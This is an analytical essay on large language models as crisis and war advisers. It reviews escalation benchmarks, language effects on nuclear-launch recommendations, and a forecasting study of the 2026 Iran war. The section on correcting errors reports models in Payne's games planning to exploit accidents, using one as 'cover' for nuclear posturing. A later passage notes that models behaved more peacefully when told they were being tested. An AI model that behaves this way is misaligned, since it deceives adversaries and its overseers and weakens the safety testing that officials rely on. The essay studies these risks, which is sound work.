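In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, recommendations varied greatly with the model and the country it advised. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so which model a Chinese government chose could matter more than the model's country of origin. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly.

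The nuclear share also varied with the country advised, averaging 31% across the models for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Some of this variation may reflect real doctrine. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

This result is compatible with an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, although the two seem to conflict. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all the models tested were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. That benchmark counted escalation in general, so a model that recommended conventional pressure to Washington and nuclear threats to Pyongyang could fit both results.

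If models rely on the same assumptions when they forecast an opponent's behaviour, rival advisers could make the same error about one country. Both might predict, for example, that Beijing will hold back. This shared prediction would be harmless, and even calming, as long as Beijing did hold back. It would be dangerous if Beijing departed from its usual behaviour, because Washington would be unprepared and Beijing's own adviser might not have warned that Washington would be surprised. This is a conjecture, because neither benchmark tested forecasts.

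Jensen and colleagues' scenarios were not novel either, since they drew partly on past crises. They also had no correct answer, so a high share of nuclear responses shows a leaning, which may or may not be an error.

### Two simulations about Greenland

American pressure on Denmark over Greenland comes closest to an unprecedented structure in these studies, because an alliance's strongest member is trying to take territory from a weaker one. It is still only partly new, since the United States secretly offered to buy the island in 1946.

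In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in about 3,600 five-round games. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level. The models shifted in the same direction even though the Chinese ones weighed power differently from the Western ones.

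*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Qwen, with American graduate students in four exercises, one of them about Greenland and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second, when the models also agreed less with each other. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but so did the students, so the exercises themselves may explain part of the rise.

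The Arctic exercise produced the least agreement between models and students. This could be because the scenario was novel, but with only four exercises, it could just as well be because of the particular options offered.

In both studies, the models moved together towards harsher action. But Solopova and colleagues' models often disagreed about which action to take, which would make an opponent's next step harder to guess.

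### Losing the side that notices

When only one government's AI adviser is wrong, the other government's adviser may detect the error. If it reports that the rival has mistaken an exercise for an attack, its government can telephone, publish evidence or postpone the exercise. Neither government gets such a warning from its adviser when both advisers are wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often the better-informed side actually corrects the other. Let p be each adviser's error rate, j the share of crises in which both are wrong, and c the chance that a side with a correct adviser puts the other right. The share of crises in which an error goes uncorrected is

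2(p − j)(1 − c) + j = 2p(1 − c) + (2c − 1)j.

More joint failure raises the share of crises with an uncorrected error only if c is above one half. Suppose each adviser is wrong in 20% of crises. If the better-informed side corrects the other's error 80% of the time, independent errors leave about 10% of crises with an uncorrected error, and errors that always coincide leave 20%. If it corrects the error only 30% of the time, independent errors leave 26% and coinciding errors still leave 20%. Joint failure is then less harmful because it concentrates the errors in fewer crises. The formula treats a crisis with two errors as no worse than a crisis with one, which understates the harm of joint failure if each government's mistake provokes the other.

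Payne's simulated accidents give some reason to doubt that c is high. An accident occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that caused it knew that the escalation was unintended. That side could have said so in its public statement, but in several games the models planned to profit from the misunderstanding instead. Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure territory. But the games rewarded taking territory, and real governments have stronger reasons to prevent an accidental war.

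### Country, language and instructions

One objection is that a real adviser knows whom it works for. Rival advisers will therefore receive different instructions in different languages, which could pull their errors apart. There is good evidence that these things matter:

- **Country.** *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that telling models to answer as a Chinese patriot tilted their answers towards China's view, often dramatically. *Echoes of Power* (2025) found a tilt without any such instruction. On 50 questions about world affairs, ChatGPT and DeepSeek each reflected the perspective of its home country.
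- **Language.** Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, found that every model they tested, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin. A model's origin, the language and the topic had about equal effects.

These findings suggest that rival advisers are less likely to repeat the same false claim than to share a bias towards their own side. An adviser that favours Beijing's view in Mandarin and one that favours Washington's in English will give conflicting accounts of the world, and both may overrate their own side, as in the patrol-boat example. However, the studies mostly measured opinions, and a model that favours China's claim to an island may still correctly forecast that China will give way.

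Language can also change whether a model recommends force. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a state called Alpha in a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none, so a launch wins at once without retaliation. The table shows how often some of the models recommended a launch when Alpha was already winning. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

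| Model | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |

In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims.

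Some models from the United States, France and China launched almost every time when prompted in English, and changing the language made little difference to them. Rival governments using these models could therefore receive the same recommendation in different languages, although Touchent did not test Chinese. The game was new on the surface, with an invented resource called "oranium", but its rules stated exactly what a launch would do, which nobody can tell an adviser in a crisis without precedent.

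Instructions can reduce escalation as well. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's simulation with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Making its output less random lowered the score by up to 48%. In Chupilkin's experiment, telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values made all 20 less willing to start a war, and their average willingness fell from 21 to 7.

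Two governments that both used cautious instructions could therefore both receive advice that leans towards calm. But a government may hesitate to be the first to use such instructions, because opponents in Payne's open-ended games learned that they could exploit GPT-5.2's restraint. Chupilkin's result also suggests that a headquarters could misjudge its own adviser. If a safety test is recognisable as a test, the adviser may look more peaceful there than in use, and both sides could make this mistake.

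### Officials between advice and action

Officials can reject an adviser's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The launch rates and nuclear shares above therefore measure only what the advisers recommend.

None of these simulations gave a model's advice to officials and recorded what they then decided, which Jensen and colleagues list as future work. Some of the models' failings might be easy for an official to spot. When Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24% of the escalation prompts. An official who asked twice would often notice that the advice was unreliable, but asking again would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

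Officials are probably more likely to stop an AI adviser's mistaken call for escalation than to catch its mistaken report that nothing unusual is happening. A commander can reject a recommendation to strike, and usually has strong reasons to hesitate, but has no decision to make after a reassuring report unless an ambassador, an intelligence officer or the other government raises the alarm.

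## The Middle East war of 2026 as a test

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, March 2026) tested models on a war that broke out after their training cutoffs, while the fighting was still going on. Forecasts about a real war can be compared with what happens, unlike forecasts about a simulated crisis.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

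### Forty-two questions and one news file

Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the strikes, and 6 March. For each moment they wrote three to five questions, 42 in all, that could soon be checked against events, such as whether Iran would retaliate or NATO would join the war. They also asked the same five open questions at every moment, including how and when the war would end.

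Three of the five models were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) and two were Chinese (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5). The Gemini model was a preview of the "Lite" version and the Qwen model was fairly small, so neither was its developer's best model.

Before each question, each model received a file of news articles published before that moment, newest first, from outlets such as Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, but the file held at most 480,000 characters, so the oldest articles were dropped once it was full. The researchers kept repetitive and conflicting reports because a real adviser would face them too. Each model answered each question once, giving its reasoning and then a probability. It had no search tool and no instructions about which government it was advising.

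The file contained some later news. One question, set on 28 February before Iran had responded, asked whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's published answer lists Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries and names Khamenei's successor, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. This information probably got in because news sites often update pages after publishing them. The other four models apparently overlooked it, and wrote as though even the American strikes mentioned in the question were still hypothetical. Some of the scores may therefore be too high, and Claude's may be the most inflated.

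Another problem is that a model may mistake reports of a real crisis for fiction, as Qwen at first did when answering the same question. Its working notes described the file as "simulated future news from 2026". Later in the notes it switched to treating the text as current reality, and it gave a 90% chance of retaliation, so the confusion did no harm in this case.

### What the scores mean

Li, Li and Zhou scored the forecasts with

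score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |pₖ − yₖ|,

where N is the number of questions, pₖ is the model's probability for event k, and yₖ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. A program that always answered 50% would score 0.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
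| Thresholds and new participants | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The models did better than the 50% program in all four subjects, and best on economics. Li, Li and Zhou suggest that the effects of a blocked strait or a closed gas plant follow a chain of causes that models can trace, whereas the intentions of several governments are ambiguous. But some of the economic questions were also easy. For example, the models had to say whether oil prices might become volatile after attacks on oil tankers, and whether importers would look for other suppliers after Qatar stopped producing gas.

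The models' average was lowest, at 0.55 on only three questions, for the moment when the war had drawn in nine countries and Israel had sent troops into Lebanon. All five models were right that the war would spread further. The low average comes from the other two questions, about ground operations by several countries and Iranian support for the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. The Chinese models did relatively well. Kimi averaged 0.78 and Qwen 0.62, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 0.42 for Gemini and 0.35 for Claude.

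Differences between the models' overall scores are hard to interpret because the scoring rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance. If it states a probability of p, its expected score is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

An honest answer of 70% earns 0.58 on average, but an answer of 100% earns 0.70. The Brier score does not have this flaw.

GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, at 0.63, while the other four models scored between 0.73 and 0.75. On the 27 questions that every model got right, GPT-5.4 averaged about 0.74 and Gemini 0.86, because GPT-5.4 gave more cautious probabilities. These questions account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two models' overall scores.

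### Where the models were wrong together

An average score does not show whether the models failed on the same questions. Li, Li and Zhou did not count shared misses, but they published every model's score on every question. A score below 0.5 means the model's probability was on the wrong side of 50%. The counts below are simple arithmetic on those scores, not the study's results.

- All five models were on the right side on 27 questions. On two more, four were right and Kimi answered exactly 50%.
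- On 11 questions, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong.
- On two questions, all five were wrong.

One of the two questions that every model got wrong was whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The models put the chance at 66 to 95%, but the study records that Iran had not done so. The other was whether the United States could deploy ground forces if the war escalated further. The models put this at 55 to 70%, reasoning that bombing alone could not secure nuclear material or change a regime, and the study counts these forecasts as wrong too. The score table does not list the outcomes, so these probabilities are inferred from the scores and the models' quoted reasoning.

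In both errors, the models forecast more escalation than took place. This also fits Spiro's finding that older models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". But the models did not rate every kind of escalation as likely. All five put the chance of nuclear weapons being used at 15% or less, and all except Kimi, which gave 50%, put the chance of NATO joining the war at 20% or less.

The wording of the questions may partly explain both misses. Claude wrote that Iran was unlikely to formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it gave 66% on the broader question about commitments, where restrictions on inspectors might count. The question about ground forces was about what the United States "could" do "if the conflict escalates further". A model could reasonably rate that as more likely than not without predicting a deployment within days.

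Three other questions misled four of the five models:

- whether international naval forces would escort merchant ships (only Gemini was right);
- whether several countries would start ground operations (only Kimi was right);
- whether bodies such as the EU and the UN would push for negotiations after Iran apologised to its neighbours (only Gemini was right).

The quoted answers do not make clear which way the models erred on these three.

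To see whether American and Chinese models failed together, one can count the questions that both models in each pair got wrong. The last column shows the number expected if their errors were independent, given each model's error rate.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Questions both got wrong, on average | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese | 6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| American and American | 3 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
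| Chinese and Chinese | 1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

American and Chinese models were wrong together on about one question in ten, roughly four times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. When an American model was wrong, a given Chinese model was also wrong 52% of the time, compared with 13% across all the questions. Two models from the same country were wrong together about as often as an American and a Chinese model were. No question had all three American models on one side of 50% and both Chinese models on the other.

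The number of joint failures depended more on which models were paired than on which countries they came from. Kimi and Gemini were both wrong on only two questions, which every model missed. Qwen and GPT-5.4 were both wrong on six, as were Qwen and Claude. On this set of questions, two governments using Kimi and Gemini would have had a third as many joint failures as two using Qwen and GPT-5.4. With so few errors, though, one or two different answers would change the ranking.

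These counts show joint failure without identifying its cause, since shared difficulty alone could produce the excess over independence.

The counts also depend on how long the researchers waited for each event. They gave each question at least a week to resolve and marked an event that had not happened by then as a "no". On 6 March, all five models thought it unlikely that the war would begin to lose intensity, and the researchers counted them as right. A ceasefire began 33 days later. With a five-week window, this would have been a third unanimous miss, with the models expecting too much fighting rather than too little, as in the other two.

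The answers to the questions that split the models also depend on the time window. The models disagreed on 6 March about whether Iran might start seeking ceasefire negotiations, and by 8 April Iran had agreed to a ceasefire. On 4 May the US Navy started an operation to escort merchant ships, and it paused the operation a day later.

### The expectation of a short war

The models made their most consequential shared error in answers to an open question, which the scores do not cover. At each moment in the study, Li, Li and Zhou asked the models for the most probable route to a resolution and a realistic timeline. Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted a narrow nuclear deal, with Oman as mediator and technical talks in Vienna. The models interpreted the American build-up mainly as pressure on Iran.

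The answers they gave to the checkable questions on the same day were hard to reconcile with one another. The table shows the probabilities implied by the scores for two questions on 27 February.

| Model | The United States strikes Iran | The United States prioritises sanctions or diplomacy over force | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 126% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% | 140% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 135% |
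| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 126% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% | 140% |

The two outcomes can overlap a little, since a government could strike once and then return to talks, but not enough to explain a sum of 140%. Each model received the questions separately, so it could not check its answers against each other. An official who asked only the first question would have expected war, while one who asked Qwen, GPT-5.4 or Gemini only the second would have expected more diplomacy. Staff could easily catch this kind of error by asking both questions and adding up the answers.

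Li, Li and Zhou summarised how the models' timelines changed as the war went on, treating Qwen and Kimi together:

| Model | Forecast on 27–28 February | Forecast on 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tactical de-escalation in 1–4 weeks, interim framework in 1–3 months | First meaningful de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | From intense combat to a ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
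| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transition of power in 1–3 months | High-intensity pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | Military de-escalation and political transition in 2–6 weeks | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The first ceasefire began on 8 April, 39 days into the war. That was within the early ranges of Claude, Qwen and Kimi and somewhat later than GPT-5.4 and Gemini had predicted, so all five forecast the first pause well.

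They were much too optimistic as forecasts of a settlement. Talks in Islamabad failed within a week of the ceasefire, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, three and a half months after it started, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. The United States resumed its blockade six days later. Iran's Houthi allies launched an offensive in Yemen in September and sent waves of drones and missiles against Saudi Arabia in October.

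In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes by both sides, though less intense than in the first weeks. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 4 December Iran's top security official insisted the strait would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met, with no exceptions. President Trump has repeatedly said that he no longer considers a deal necessary. He also said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government.

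The longest early estimate for a ceasefire framework was eight weeks. A staff that had planned for a war of that length would have been ready for the first ceasefire, but not for a blockade that was still in force nine months after the war began. Three of the five models also predicted a political transition within three months. Khamenei's son succeeded him in March, but the Islamic Republic survived.

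The models later corrected much of this error. By 6 March they predicted a fragile pause within one or two months and a lasting political settlement within several months to years. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi described the long-term result as a frozen conflict, which is close to the situation ABC News reported in November, although ships were still catching fire. Gemini's revised forecast was less accurate. It predicted that hostilities would cease within three to six months, but they were continuing when that period ended in early September.

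Current documents therefore moved all the models away from their first forecast within about a week. That is good evidence that retrieval helps, but a government that had planned for a short war might already have used up many of its missiles by then.

Comparable human forecasts would show whether people made the same mistake, but nobody put the 42 questions to human forecasters. The news file gives only a few hints of what people expected. Qwen's notes on it mention:

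- a report of 15 February that American operations might last for weeks;
- a claim by a source on 18 February that there was a 90% chance of military action;
- an Israeli warning of a "war of attrition" on 26 February.

So at least some people were more certain of war than most of the models were, or were already considering a long war. But these are isolated remarks that journalists thought worth reporting, so they don't show what analysts in general believed. The models also had the same articles when they forecast a quick settlement.

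### One news file for every model

All five models read the same articles, so a shared error could have come from those articles as easily as from similar training. One of the study's examples concerns the 12-day war of June 2025, when Israel and the United States fought Iran, and Iran responded to the American strikes with restraint. Li, Li and Zhou credit several models with recognising that this precedent no longer applied, because Iran had survived the earlier attack and lost its fear of total war. Claude attributed that argument to a Responsible Statecraft analysis among the articles. Gemini made much the same argument and put the phrase "paralyzing caution" in quotation marks. Both models may have been repeating an analysis they had just read.

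The same could be true of the early timelines, since the file included a report of operations lasting weeks. But some disagreements must have come from the models themselves, because they all read the same file. The news before the war included encouraging remarks from Omani mediators, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave them much more weight than Claude did. When British opposition politicians urged their government to join the strikes, Gemini put the chance of direct British involvement at 65%, while Claude put it at 18% because Britain had stayed out of the first wave and had no warships in the Gulf.

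Real rivals would also have had different files, including secret reports. The study names no Chinese or Iranian outlets among its sources, and its questions and articles were in English. The American and Chinese models may therefore have failed together more often than real advisers would have on those questions.

Researchers could measure this by giving each model the common file in one run and, in another, a file drawn from its own country's press and official statements. If the American and Chinese models still missed the same questions with different files, the news articles would be a less likely explanation. Li, Li and Zhou have released the models' answers, so others could rescore the original forecasts over longer periods. No later study appears to have done this or to have tested rival models on the same war.

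The test provides only limited evidence about rival advisers, although it included both American and Chinese models. The United States was at war with Iran, China was an outside power, and no model represented Iran. No model was advising a government about an opponent that relied on another of the models. The study can therefore show whether American and Chinese models make the same false claim about a third country, but not whether each would overrate its own side or misread the other.

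The war was also new mainly because of when it happened. It followed the war of June 2025 by eight months, and the models had a month of reporting on the build-up before the first question. Strategists had discussed a closure of the Strait of Hormuz for decades. The killing of a supreme leader in the opening strikes was much less familiar, and the models handled it fairly well. They predicted that his successor would escalate to look strong, and all five correctly forecast that the new leadership would retaliate rather than negotiate. But that forecast could have been based on what is known about other governments under attack. The study did not test the models on a new weapon or a situation without precedent.
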